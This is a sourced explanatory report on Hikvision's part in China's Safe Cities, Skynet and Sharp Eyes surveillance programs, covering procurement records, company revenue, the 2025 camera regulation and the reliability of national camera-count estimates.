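# Hikvision in China's domestic surveillance programs: Skynet, Sharp Eyes and Safe Cities

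## What are Safe Cities, Skynet and Sharp Eyes, and who runs them?

Hikvision is a partly state-owned company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that makes surveillance cameras, video recorders and the software that runs them. Since 2003, the Chinese state has run programs that covered first its cities and then its villages with police-linked cameras. Hikvision has supplied these programs with cameras, recorders and software, and has sometimes built whole systems for them.

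There are four such surveillance programs: Safe Cities, Skynet, Smart Cities and Sharp Eyes. The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police ministry, oversaw Safe Cities, a campaign begun in 2003 to use video in managing and policing cities. Skynet (Tianwang in Chinese) grew out of it in 2005. According to *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, part of an investigation by the Asia Society's online magazine ChinaFile, Skynet was meant to provide round-the-clock camera coverage of major streets, schools and business centres, and part-time coverage of minor streets. It is unrelated to China's hunt for fugitives abroad and a US spy program, both also called Skynet.

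These early systems were hard to connect to one another. Tian Guang, an executive at a Chinese video-networking company, told China Trade News (2012) that the builders of the first Safe Cities had no standard to follow, and that linking systems was getting harder as more manufacturers added more kinds of products. GB/T 28181, a national standard for how police-linked video systems transmit and exchange footage, took effect in June 2012, nine years after the program began. The ministry wanted police forces across the country to share their video by 2015.

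Smart Cities followed in 2012 and combined the cameras with networked sensors and other data, for managing traffic as well as for policing. Sharp Eyes (Xueliang), which began in 2015, extended the cameras to the countryside and aimed to connect rural and urban networks. Its name comes from a Communist Party slogan, "the people have sharp eyes". China Digital Times' *Sharper Eyes* recounts that officials used the slogan heavily in the Cultural Revolution, when the Party rewarded citizens for spying on neighbours and relatives.

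In practice the four are hard to tell apart. ChinaFile found that purchasing documents citing Skynet list much the same equipment as those citing Sharp Eyes, and some cite two programs at once. The program named in a contract is therefore a poor guide to what the supplier delivered.

### The 2015 targets

Sharp Eyes is based on a policy document that nine Party and state bodies issued in May 2015. The police ministry alone had overseen the earlier programs, but the signatories of this document included the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, and a Party commission for public order. They cited crime as a reason, along with "social management" and "safeguarding national security and social stability". Officials were particularly worried that better transport and communications let people cross jurisdictions, band together and "assemble illegally".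 ChinaFile found this concern repeated in the same wording across many government documents.

The nine bodies set two targets for 2020. Cameras should cover all "key public areas", and every camera in those areas should be networked so that its footage would be available on shared systems.

The official target covers only selected "key" public areas, but later accounts often left out the word "key". Xinhua kept it in a report that China Daily published as *China to fully cover key public areas with video surveillance by 2020* (2015), while an article on the website of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, gave the goal as 100 percent of China's public spaces. A national standard for key areas, the Standardization Administration of PRC's *Specifications for Video and Image Information Collection in Public Security Key Areas* (2018), sets out where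 to film and how sharp the picture must be. For instance, where the police need to make out facial features, a person's head must be at least 300 pixels wide.

The meaning of "100 percent" coverage also varied from place to place. Officials in Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, defined it as 100 cameras per square kilometre, according to ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*. They planned for 30 per square kilometre, or about 9,900 cameras, and called that 30 percent. By that measure, Chicago, which had some 30,000 government cameras in 2018, would have had 50 percent coverage. In October 2015, five months after the nine bodies published their targets, Beijing's police announced that video covered 100 percent of the capital during the national holiday, China Daily (2015) reported. Four years later, the city was still trying to complete a platform that would bring together the cameras of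 its separate departments.

According to a 2021 article on CSET's site, no public report established whether China had reached its coverage target, though the available reports suggested that it had come very close. Each locality counts coverage in its own way, so a national figure would mean little.

The evidence on networking is clearer, and it suggests that at least some places missed the target. In August 2022 the government of Jinzhai County, in Anhui province, was still telling its departments to merge their cameras and break up "information islands", in *关于深化全县公共场所视频监控资源整合共享工作的实施方案* (2022). Richer places also had work left. Shanghai's Putuo District government listed full coverage and full sharing as goals for its publicly funded cameras in *普陀区公共安全视频图像信息系统管理暂行办法* (2024), four years after the deadline.

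### Pingyi county and grid management

The forerunner of Sharp Eyes was a camera network in Pingyi, a county of about one million people in Shandong province. The county government began installing cameras in urban and rural areas in 2013. By 2016 it had more than 28,500, about one for every 35 residents, with at least six in every village. The county had about 300 police officers, or one for every 95 cameras, far more than they could watch.

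So the county had residents help monitor the footage. Villagers could watch it live at home through boxes connected to their televisions, and press a button to summon the police if something looked wrong. They could also watch on their phones. One resident told state media of reporting a collapsed manhole cover, and another had suspected a multilevel marketing scheme in a nearby building, which the police reportedly broke up with warnings and fines. CSET drew these details from Chinese state media, which had every reason to pick successes. The reports don't show how many households ever used the button.

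Pingyi's arrangement built on an older practice, grid management. Officials divide a locality into small units, such as a neighbourhood or an apartment compound, and assign each to a paid worker, who tracks its residents, buildings and organisations and reports anything notable to superiors. Beijing's Dongcheng district tried the method in 2004, and it later spread across the country. A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that he expected a worker with 200 families to remember roughly who lived there after one month, to know the basic facts about each family after three, and to know every family member after six. ChinaFile calls grid management the low-tech foundation of the present surveillance system.

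Sharp Eyes added cameras to the grid. Dahlia Peterson, then a research analyst at CSET, described a general pattern in which residents watch footage from their own grid unit and the city combines the reports from all the units. The details vary from town to town. The system appeals to thinly staffed rural police forces because residents do the watching at almost no cost to the police.

### Who buys the equipment

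Most of what outsiders know about the programs comes from procurement notices, which government bodies publish to invite bids or name the winner. ChinaFile collected about 76,000 notices and related documents on surveillance technology from the Chinese Government Procurement Network, dated between 2004 and mid-May 2020. Roughly 22,000 of the notices announce an award. The notices list more than 8,500 agencies as buyers, from town offices to national bodies.

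To see what kind of agency was buying, ChinaFile sorted the awards by words in the purchaser's name:

| Purchaser | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Public security bureaus (local police) | 65% |
| "People's governments" of towns, counties and cities | 16% |
| Political and legal affairs commissions (Party) | 7% |
| Urban management bureaus, which keep order on the streets | 6% |
| Party offices for stability maintenance, comprehensive management or petitions | 3% |
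| Other Communist Party offices | under 1% |
| None of these | 2% |

The police dominate the table, but it understates the Party's role. The Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission supervises the Ministry of Public Security, and local commissions supervise local public security bureaus. In 2018 the leadership dissolved the public-order commission that had co-signed the 2015 document and gave its work to the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The shares are also based on the number of awards rather than their value, so a county bureau's order for a few cameras counts as much as a city's order for a whole platform.

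Procurement notices record what officials wanted and, where there is an award, what they agreed to buy. They don't show whether anyone installed the equipment or could make it work, and bidders probably oversold their products. Coverage is also uneven. ChinaFile found few notices from Xinjiang and thought it likely that officials there had removed some or never posted them. The winning bidder is usually a third party that buys equipment from several makers, so the name of a manufacturer such as Hikvision tends to appear deep in an appendix, if at all.

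### Why the result is a patchwork

Central bodies set the goals, and thousands of local offices meet them through separate contracts. *南京市六合区升级版技防城建设实施方案* (2017), a plan by the video surveillance leading group of Nanjing's Luhe District, illustrates the process. Three provincial offices issued a construction standard, the city wrote a plan, and Luhe then wrote its own to carry out the nine-body document and finish the upgrade by the end of 2018. Local purchases add up over the years. Officials in Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 people in Guangdong, bought at least 1,400 cameras in at least six rounds of purchasing between 2006 and 2019.

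Each national campaign also reached different places at different times, and local authorities bought what they could afford of the technology then available. ChinaFile concluded in 2020 that no single database held the country's surveillance data, and that even an advanced tracking system might be unable to follow a target across a county line. The police ministry and its branches alone kept at least six separate databases.

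A common technical standard has not solved the problem, because cameras belong to different owners and sit on networks that the authorities keep apart. A 2026 tender from the Shanghai Public Security Bureau's branch in Changning, a central district, *上海市公安局长宁分局新一代视频联网设备配套升级改造项目招标需求文件*, describes a police video system that follows GB/T 28181 and can manage up to a million camera channels. But the system can connect only cameras that the police themselves built, and it shares video poorly with the network that other government departments use. The police wanted equipment to connect other owners' cameras, and a secured link to the district's Sharp Eyes platform. They may well have had other ways to get such footage, such as requesting it, but in 2026 they were still trying to buy the direct connection that the nine bodies had wanted by 2020.

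That is hard to reconcile with AP's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch*, which describes policing systems that link China's cameras and let the authorities track virtually anyone. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned ChinaFile against overstating the disorder. She said there was some chaos but also a lot of standardisation, and that the projects run for decades and do not need to be perfect to be effective. It seems that the system has real gaps and that the police can still do a great deal with it when it is only partly connected.

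### After Sharp Eyes

China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 stressed local governance through the grid system and promised to strengthen the "prevention and control system for public security", according to CSET's article. Local governments continued to do the buying. In 2025 the government of Anting, a town on the edge of Shanghai, sought its own complete networked video service through the Jiading District Government Procurement Center's *安亭镇公共安全视频监控图像联网应用服务项目*.

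The larger change was a national regulation on public cameras. The police ministry drafted rules in 2016, the year after the nine-body document, according to Sixth Tone's *China unveils first draft law on public video surveillance*, but the State Council, China's cabinet, did not adopt a regulation until December 2024. The *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), or Regulations on the Management of Public Security Video Image Information Systems, has been in force since 1 April 2025.

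The regulation sets out who may install cameras in each type of public place. Governments at county level or above build the systems on main roads, bridges and squares, in tunnels and around sensitive sites, and pay for them from their own budgets. In shopping centres, schools, hospitals, stations and trains, whoever runs the place must install the cameras, and government departments guide where they film. Nobody else may install cameras in either group of places. In other public places, only a person or body with a duty to keep the place safe may install them, and only where public security requires it. Nobody may install cameras inside hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, public toilets, bathhouses or changing rooms. A company that does so faces a fine of up to 20,000 yuan, or about $2,760 (Laney Zhang, summary of the regulation, Law Library of Congress, 2025).

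Operators of the systems in the first two groups must keep footage for at least 30 days. After that, they must delete footage that has served its purpose, unless another law sets a different period. The regulation sets no maximum, so operators can keep footage that the police still consider useful. They must also log who views the footage and why.

State bodies may view and take footage for law enforcement, emergencies and other statutory duties. They must act within the powers and procedures set by other laws and take no more than the task requires, but the regulation does not itself require a court order or outside approval. With the operator's agreement, private individuals can see footage that concerns them, or a relative or ward, to protect life, health or property.

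Operators must register their systems with the county police, giving the location, the number and type of cameras, and the storage period. The Beijing Public Security Bureau's notice, *北京市公安局关于开展公共安全视频图像信息系统备案工作的公告*, set a deadline of 1 July 2025 for systems already running and directed operators to an online platform of the Ministry of Public Security. Registration gives the police an inventory of cameras they do not own. The police also inspect the systems and impose the fines. Under the regulation, superiors or other competent authorities discipline officers who break the rules, and serious cases fall under criminal law.

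## What has Hikvision supplied, and how large is its part?

Hikvision has worked on these programs both as a general contractor responsible for a whole system and as a manufacturer whose equipment other companies buy and install. A few large contracts document its work as a general contractor. Its equipment sales to other companies are probably far more common but much harder to trace.

### State control

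A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) founded Hikvision in 2001, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project (2023), an advocacy group in Washington. The project said five state-owned companies together owned over 40 percent of Hikvision. The International Campaign for Tibet's *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet* gave a similar figure, over 42 percent, in 2018.

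The rest of the shares trade in Shenzhen, where Hikvision listed in May 2010. The state's stake gives it control. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names CETC as the company's "actual controller" and CETHIK, part of the CETC group, as its controlling shareholder.

The two groups have also shared leaders. *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chen Zongnian, then Hikvision's chairman, also headed CETC's 52nd Institute and served as Communist Party secretary of CETHIK. He joined China's national legislature in 2018. CSIS found it difficult to say where Hikvision began and CETC ended, and concluded that government contracts had helped launch Hikvision.

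### Whole systems: Chongqing and Shanghe

Hikvision's largest known role in a Safe Cities project was in Chongqing, a south-western municipality of more than 31 million people. In late 2010, a few months after its stock market listing, the company became general contractor for the municipality-wide system. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *800M USD mega-contract awarded to Hikvision for city safe project* (2010), the plan was for more than 500,000 video surveillance points, or roughly one for every 63 residents. Hikvision was to design and deploy the system as well as supply the equipment. Construction was to start in 2011 and take two or three years, with a total investment of more than $800 million.

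The job included upgrading Chongqing's existing cameras and linking them to the new ones. Departments at municipal, county and village level were to share video for policing, traffic, city management and emergencies. In 2011 the planned investment rose by about half, to RMB 7.7 billion ($1.2 billion). SDM, a security-industry magazine, reported the increase as a contract renewal that Hikvision had announced.

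These are the largest sums linked to Hikvision's domestic work. They are the planned investment in the project, which may include work by other companies, so they are not necessarily Hikvision's income. Both accounts date from the project's first year, so they can't show how many of the 500,000 points Hikvision completed or how much Chongqing eventually paid.

About ten years later Hikvision won a much smaller contract in Shanghe, a county in Shandong province. Biometric Update's *Hikvision to deploy 1,900 cameras with face biometrics*, drawing on the surveillance trade publication IPVM, put its value at an estimated $33 million. The contract covered about 1,900 cameras, all for facial recognition. The county police had offered the work as a 12-year public-private partnership, in which the company typically finances and runs a system and the government repays it over the life of the contract.

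The system was also expected to connect to cameras in private spaces such as businesses, and to the Sharp Eyes platform of Jinan, the capital of Shandong. (Biometric Update mistakenly calls Jinan a neighbouring province.) Shanghe's police were therefore buying access to many more cameras than the 1,900 in the contract.

The price works out at about $17,400 per camera, or $1,450 a year over the 12 years. Cameras alone are unlikely to account for that, because an ordinary Hikvision network camera cost RMB 850, about $120, in a 2026 bid for a Sharp Eyes project. Face-recognition models cost more, but much of the money presumably pays for networking, software, storage and upkeep. A general contractor can earn from all of these, while a manufacturer earns only from the equipment it sells.

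Hikvision was the only manufacturer to bid for the Shanghe contract. The other three bidders were system integrators, which assemble other makers' equipment and win most such contracts.

### Cameras in other companies' contracts

The RMB 850 camera comes from a Sharp Eyes purchase by the district Party committee's political and legal affairs commission in Jianxi, a district of Luoyang in Henan province. A telecom engineering firm, Henan Communications Engineering Bureau, submitted a price list that included 500 Hikvision cameras of two types for RMB 475,000. The list also included power supplies, 20 mobile police terminals, two storage units and 96 hard disks, all made by Hikvision. Together, the Hikvision products came to RMB 1.16 million, or about $162,000.

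The storage units and disks were priced at RMB 608,000, more than the cameras, so counting only cameras would miss more than half, by value, of what Hikvision stood to sell. The list also included vehicle trackers from a Shenzhen company and a server from H3C, another Chinese manufacturer. It shows what the firm offered to install, which may differ from what Jianxi received.

Signed contracts from Changzhou, in Jiangsu province, show how the choice of manufacturer can vary within one city. In December 2022 the city's procurement centre held three tenders for police video within two weeks. None is labelled Skynet or Sharp Eyes, but all three are for the same kind of police-linked cameras.

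For Changzhou's Tianning district, the police and district government signed a RMB 30.7 million contract with an integrator belonging to China Mobile, the state-owned phone company. The first camera listed in that contract, the Changzhou Public Security Bureau's *2022年常州市主城区（天宁区）视频监控智能化建设工程项目合同* (2023), is a Hikvision model. Another integrator, Zhongdian Hongxin, won the RMB 31.2 million contract for the Zhonglou district. The first camera listed in that contract, the bureau's *2022年常州市主城区（钟楼区）视频监控智能化建设工程项目合同* (2023), is from Dahua, a competing manufacturer.

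Zhongdian Hongxin also won the third tender, an RMB 15.9 million contract to link the city's police cameras. This time the first camera it listed was the same Hikvision model that Tianning bought. The integrator was evidently not committed to either maker, and Hikvision's state ownership did not guarantee that the city would choose its products.

Cameras and other equipment at the filming sites cost RMB 4.4 million, less than a third of the linking contract's total. A platform for sharing video cost RMB 4.2 million, and connecting other owners' cameras cost RMB 3.5 million. A manufacturer's share of the cameras is therefore a poor measure of its share of the spending.

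Some contracts leave out the manufacturer. In June 2026 the Party's political and legal affairs commission in Lingchuan, a county in Guangxi, signed a three-year Sharp Eyes contract with China Mobile for RMB 5.5 million. The company must keep 2,254 video feeds running, replace old cameras, store at least 30 days of footage and provide the fibre connections. This comes to about RMB 816, or $114, per feed per year.

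Lingchuan's contract specifies the cameras' resolution, lenses and night vision in detail but not their manufacturer, which leaves the brand largely up to China Mobile. The commission is paying for working video feeds. If fewer than 95 percent are online in a month, China Mobile loses part of that month's fee, and if fewer than half are, the commission can withhold all of it.

Other local bodies have made similar deals with telecom and cable companies. Police in Sanjiang, also in Guangxi, agreed in February 2026 to lease a system with at least 88 face-detecting cameras from China Telecom. The Xincheng Road subdistrict in Shanghai bought a complete Sharp Eyes service from a local cable television network for RMB 4.9 million. Hikvision may have made some of the cameras in such systems, but a search of award notices for its name would not find them.

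### What C4ADS found in four regions

The largest recent attempt to trace suppliers through procurement records is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a research group in Washington. It examined government and corporate records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, put the number of government procurement records at 346,298. Nearly half came from Inner Mongolia.

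To find the relevant contracts, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data". It flagged a record only if at least two terms appeared, because a single term might turn up in an order for school computers or traffic lights. Introvigne (2026), in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, reports that this left 368 contracts in Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia's Tibetan service reports that it left 438 out of more than 41,000 records in Tibet.

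On these figures, C4ADS flagged about 1 percent of the Tibetan records and 0.3 percent of those from Xinjiang. This does not mean Tibet bought more surveillance, because the Xinjiang records begin only in September 2020, after much of the region's surveillance build-up, while the Tibetan records begin in 2019. C4ADS cautioned that comparisons between regions are only indicative and that governments may not publish their most sensitive contracts.

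Contracts in Xinjiang were spread across many suppliers. Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, a local company, had the most, with 14 of the 368, followed by China Mobile's Xinjiang branch with ten and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. Together the three had about 8 percent. Public security bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 contracts, or 15 percent, far below their 65 percent share of the awards that ChinaFile studied nationwide. They may still have been the largest group of buyers, since Kondi describes them as the main purchasers across the four regions.

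Kondi also found that projects relied largely on domestic distributors, above all the three biggest telecom companies. This fits the contracts from Jiangsu and Guangxi, so the practice is not limited to the border regions. The report's summary lists Hikvision and Uniview, another Chinese camera maker, among the major manufacturers of the equipment. This is good evidence that Hikvision remains an important supplier in these regions, but the summary gives no count for either company, so it does not establish Hikvision's share.

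### Dahua, Uniview and smaller rivals

Hikvision ranked first and Dahua second in a 2022 ranking of the world's security companies by sales, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*. Those sales include equipment for shops, factories and homes in many countries, so the ranking does not measure each company's share of Chinese police orders.

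Hikvision is one of many manufacturers that ChinaFile found in the procurement documents. Others include Dahua, Uniview, the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, lesser-known names such as Yueshi, Sunell and Ausee, and the Shenzhen subsidiary of Infinova, a company based in New Jersey. The International Campaign for Tibet discusses the telecom equipment maker Huawei alongside Hikvision in its account of surveillance in Tibet.

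Lingchuan's contract requires a platform that can connect systems from Hikvision, Dahua, Kedacom, Uniview and Tiandy, which it describes as mainstream domestic manufacturers. The county evidently expected a mix of brands. This compatibility also makes it easier to change suppliers or add another maker's cameras without replacing the old ones, so Hikvision can be the largest supplier in a place without controlling the system there.

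### What Hikvision earns from public bodies

Hikvision's Public Service Business Group (PBG) sells to police and other public bodies in China. PBG brought in RMB 5.83 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *2026年7月25日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), Hikvision's record of a call with investors. This was about an eighth of the company's revenue.

| Business | Revenue, first half of 2026 (RMB billion) | Share of total | Change on a year earlier |
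|---|---|---|---|
| PBG (public bodies in China) | 5.83 | 12.5% | +4.7% |
| EBG (larger enterprises in China) | 7.73 | 16.5% | +3.6% |
| SMBG (smaller businesses in China) | 4.62 | 9.9% | +13.6% |
| Other domestic main business | 0.52 | 1.1% | not given |
| Main business abroad | 12.95 | 27.6% | +5.8% |
| Newer businesses, such as robots and storage | 15.17 | 32.4% | +28.9% |
| Total | 46.82 | 100% | +12.0% |

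PBG's revenue is an unreliable measure of Hikvision's sales to police. It includes sales to other public bodies, which makes it too high, but it may also omit equipment that reached police through a distributor or telecom company, because Hikvision may record those sales under another unit. Both errors could be large, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

In 2024, Hikvision's foreign and newer businesses together earned more than its main domestic business for the first time, according to its annual report. Hikvision (2026) put total revenue for 2025 at RMB 92.5 billion, almost unchanged from 2024. Subtracting the foreign and newer businesses leaves about RMB 39.8 billion, or 43 percent, for the main domestic business, of which PBG is only one part.

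PBG's revenue grew in the first half of 2026, but more slowly than the company's, so its share of the total fell from about 13.3 percent a year earlier to 12.5 percent. Its revenue for those six months was less than the RMB 7.7 billion planned for Chongqing alone in 2011.

One possible reason for the weakness at home is that local governments are short of money. Hikvision's annual report lists changes in government spending and slower payment by customers among the risks to its business. Lingchuan's payment terms would suit a county short of money, since it pays a third of the price after accepting the system and the rest at the end of the second and third years. But Hikvision's warnings cover its whole business, so they do not show how much PBG lost because of local budgets.

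Another possibility is that governments had already bought most of the cameras they wanted. Hikvision told investors in July 2026 that the industry had been declining since 2021, the year after the Sharp Eyes deadline, and that security products need replacing every five to eight years, an age some had now reached. The timing fits a building boom that ended around 2020, followed by a first round of replacements, as does Lingchuan's project, which mostly renews existing cameras.

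Tight budgets would also lead governments to put off replacing old cameras, so the two causes are hard to separate. As a further reason, Hikvision says it chose to withdraw from price wars in China and concentrate on more profitable sales. Its gross margin did rise by 4.8 percentage points in the first half of 2026, to just under 50 percent, but that figure is for the whole company. Hikvision also has a motive to describe lost orders as a choice.

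Some of PBG's recent growth may also reflect higher prices. The cost of storage parts has risen sharply since September 2025, and hard disks were a large part of the Luoyang bid. Hikvision attributes the recovery to replacement orders and new AI products. The revenue figures alone do not distinguish higher prices from larger purchases by public bodies.

### Hikvision's defence and its critics

Hikvision presents its work for Chinese cities as a public safety service. When the company announced the Chongqing project, its president, Hu Yangzhong, called the project "a milestone" and said Hikvision wanted to provide comprehensive city surveillance "to improve public safety". In its 2024 annual report, the company wrote that it had an effective system for legal compliance and described its treatment in some foreign countries as "standing, severe repression".

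The main dispute is about what Hikvision knew of the purposes of its contracts, and most of the evidence comes from Xinjiang. The company has denied complicity in abuses there. The Uyghur Human Rights Project argues that Hikvision not only sold cameras but also took contracts to develop and directly operate mass surveillance systems.

Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reported on a recording of a private company meeting, obtained by IPVM. According to the recording, an internal review of Hikvision's contracts with Xinjiang police found that some were a "problem" because they included language about targeting Uyghurs as a group. The company had known this since at least 2020. The finding is stronger evidence than an outside reading of the contracts because it comes from the company's own review. It also makes it hard for Hikvision to argue that it did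 not know what those customers wanted.

Hikvision has claimed that in 2018 it removed from its software all references to Uyghurs and any ability to monitor them. IPVM later obtained a signed, 85-page contract worth $6 million for Hikvision technology in Chengmai, a county in the southern island province of Hainan. Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance* relays IPVM's conclusion that the company was still targeting Uyghurs. Rushan Abbas, head of the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs, told The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) that such use of facial recognition "undermines the core principles of human rights". Like other procurement records, the contract does not show whether police in Chengmai ever used the technology to monitor Uyghurs.

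How far Hikvision can disclaim responsibility depends partly on its role in each project. When an integrator chooses its cameras for a police project, as in Changzhou, the company may know little about how the police will use them. But in Chongqing it took on the design of the whole system, and in Shanghe it bid directly for a 12-year police contract built around facial recognition, so it almost certainly knew what those systems were for.

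## How many cameras does China have, and how good are the estimates?

The Chinese government appears never to have published a national count of surveillance cameras. Figures range from 20 million to 2.76 billion, partly because they cover different sets of cameras. Some include every security camera in the country, including those in shops, factories and blocks of flats, while others include only cameras that government bodies own.

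The number of cameras that police can view is different again, because it excludes unconnected government cameras and includes private ones that feed into a police platform. In 2017, officials in Shawan, a county in Xinjiang, planned to bring in video from hotels, petrol stations, schools and street-front shops. ChinaFile found procurement notices for similar platforms in Beijing and four provinces. There seems to be no national figure for the number of cameras police can view.

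### Estimates built on shipments

Most of the national totals trace back to IHS Markit, a market research firm. In 2017 it estimated that China had 176 million cameras in 2016 and forecast 626 million by 2020, as Hersey reported for the news site TechNode. In 2019 it estimated 210 million for 2015 and 349 million for 2018, and forecast 567 million by 2021, according to TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s*, a reprint of the firm's press release.

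These two sets of numbers conflict. The later set shows more cameras in 2015 than the earlier one shows in 2016, but slower growth. To meet the 2017 forecast, China would have had to add a net total of about 112 million cameras a year. According to the 2019 figures, it had been adding about 46 million a year. IHS Markit had evidently raised its estimate of the existing stock and cut its forecast.

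The firm did not count cameras on the street. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019) drew on yearly shipment volumes that the firm had tracked since 2004, and covered 17 kinds of customer. An installed base of this type normally comes from a running sum:

cameras in use this year = cameras in use last year + cameras shipped − cameras retired

Manufacturers can report how many cameras they ship, but nobody reports when a town takes one down, so analysts have to assume a lifespan. Hikvision's replacement range is five to eight years. If shipments held steady at 50 million a year, the installed base would be 250 million with a five-year lifespan and 400 million with an eight-year lifespan.

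A longer assumed camera lifespan, a wider definition of a camera or better data on small manufacturers could explain why IHS Markit raised its figures for past years. The 2019 press release did not mention the earlier forecast. Even so, 349 million for 2018 is probably the best available total for all cameras, because it describes a past year and rests on long-running sales data, while the 567 million and 626 million figures are forecasts.

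IDC, another market research firm, forecast that China would have 2.76 billion cameras by 2022, according to Song's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022*. That is almost two for every person in China. Starting from 349 million in 2018, the country would have had to add about 600 million a year. The forecast is not credible as a number of surveillance cameras, though IDC may have counted a much broader category of device.

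### Skynet's 20, 200 and 600 million

Skynet is the police's urban program, so it should have far fewer cameras than the country as a whole. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) recounts that the state-run *People's Weekly* put Skynet's total at 20 million cameras in 2017. This is the closest thing to an official figure, but news reports had already used the same number in 2013, so it may not have come from a new count.

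In 2018 Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* wrote that Skynet had 170 million cameras and that Beijing planned to add 400 million by 2020. Those numbers are close to IHS Markit's figures for all cameras in China, public and private. Somebody probably mistook the national total for the size of the police network.

Sources also disagree about what the figure of 200 million covers. CSET used "more than 200 million" for public and private cameras together, while Chinascope, relaying a 2022 Voice of America report, attributed more than 200 million to the police's Skynet alone. Chen (2024), in *Skynet 2.0*, gave a figure of more than 600 million for Skynet. That article was about a camera system for a Chinese moon base, and the photography site PetaPixel repeated the number in its version of the story, *China to Bring a Camera Surveillance System to the Moon* (2024).

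People also use the name Skynet loosely, which adds to the confusion. In Radio Free Asia's *China ramps up surveillance of residents through video cameras* (2025), a former employee of a housing compound in Chongqing said Skynet was the official name for this kind of monitoring.

### Where 700 million comes from

The most common figure now is 700 million cameras. It had appeared by March 2023, in *Big Brother is watching* (Sharma, 2023) on the Indian news site Firstpost. Sharma gave no source for it and, in the same paragraph, cited IHS Markit's figure of 567 million for 2021.

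Sharma described the total as one camera for every two citizens. Comparitech, a British website that compares technology services, had already applied that ratio in 2019 to the forecast of 626 million cameras, according to Security Magazine. Someone may have got 700 million by halving China's population, though this is unproven.

Comparitech later adopted the 700 million figure itself. It cited IHS Markit for an estimate of about one billion cameras worldwide, then stated that 700 million of them were in China and formed Skynet. ASIS International's *The Rise of the Surveillance State* reported that an earlier Comparitech edition had put China's share of the world's cameras at 54 percent, which would be 540 million out of a billion.

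The number has since spread widely. *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?* (Laszczak, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, stated it as fact. SecurityInfoWatch's *Comparitech Report Highlights Rise in Global Surveillance, Spotlights U.S. Cities* (2025) changed it to a figure for public cameras worldwide. A 2026 chart on the data site Voronoi repeated it for China. None of them seems to be based on an official count or new independent estimate from 2025 or 2026.

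The camera registration that China's State Council ordered in 2025 could eventually provide a better count. It does not cover homes, ordinary offices or factories, so even a complete register would fall short of the national total. But if the police ministry released the register, it would be the first real count of cameras in public places.

### How a forecast became a city count

Comparitech's 2019 study gave a separate figure for each Chinese city. The South China Morning Post's *Big brother is watching you* lists its results as 168 cameras per 1,000 people in Chongqing, 159 in Shenzhen, 113 in Shanghai and 40 in Beijing.

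The website later replaced these with one national rate. It divided the forecast from 2017 of 626 million cameras by China's population, got about 439 cameras per 1,000 people, and multiplied that by the population of every city. This gave Shenzhen 5.7 million cameras and Beijing 9.6 million, though both figures were derived from the national forecast rather than counted locally.

The latest edition, from June 2025, repeats the calculation with a national total of 700 million cameras. The rate is now 494.25 per 1,000 people, which gives Shenzhen 6.7 million cameras, Beijing 11.2 million and Shanghai 15.1 million. Beijing's rate is twelve times what it was in 2019, mostly because the method changed.

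Comparitech says it used a single ratio because the local figures were old and varied widely. To defend this, it cites a report that Shenzhen had 1.34 million cameras in 2017 and planned 16.68 million. But the larger figure is only a plan, and it exceeds the population of about 13.6 million implied by Comparitech's own estimate for Shenzhen.

A bigger problem is that the study ranks China against cities where it mainly counted public cameras. Hyderabad in India comes second, with 79 cameras per 1,000 people. If China's figure of 494 is meaningful at all, it includes private cameras, so the gap between the two figures means little.

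Beijing's own plans suggest a much smaller public network. In 2019 the city wanted its departments to share a Sharp Eyes platform that could handle about 200,000 cameras, with room to expand to one million. Comparitech's estimate is 56 times the platform's planned initial capacity. Beijing could still have millions of private cameras, but its government departments are very unlikely to have run 11 million.

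The city estimates still circulate as data. Chinascope's *China's Surveillance State* repeats them from an account on X and finds "striking" differences between cities, from one camera for every 1.6 residents in Shanghai to one for every 3.5 in Chongqing. Comparitech had given both cities the same rate, so the differences can only come from using other population figures.

### What local records suggest

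Local records offer a rough check on how many cameras governments own. The table takes the number of cameras per person in five places and applies each rate to China's 1.43 billion people. The resulting totals are illustrative and are not estimates of the national count.

| Place | What the number covers | Cameras | Per 1,000 people | Scaled to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pingyi | Installed by 2016 | 28,500 | 28 | 41 million |
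| Shawan | Planned in 2017 | 4,791 | 24 | 34 million |
| Chongqing | Planned in 2010 | 500,000 | 16 | 23 million |
| Beijing | Initial size of the shared platform, 2019 | 200,000 | 9 | 13 million |
| Xiqiao | Known purchases, 2006–2019 | 1,400 | 5 | 7 million |

None of these places is representative. Pingyi was the forerunner of Sharp Eyes, so it probably had more cameras than most counties. Chongqing's figure comes from a plan that predates Sharp Eyes by five years. Shawan's figure also comes from a plan, and the county, which is in China's most heavily policed region, had only 484 cameras when officials commissioned that plan. The figures for Beijing and Xiqiao probably leave out many government cameras.

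Industry data allow a wider range. IHS Markit found that city surveillance had the largest installed base of 17 customer markets in China in 2018, so it must account for at least a seventeenth of the 349 million total, or about 21 million cameras. IDC put government's share of Chinese video surveillance sales that year at 47.6 percent, according to South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation?*. The same share of all cameras would be 166 million.

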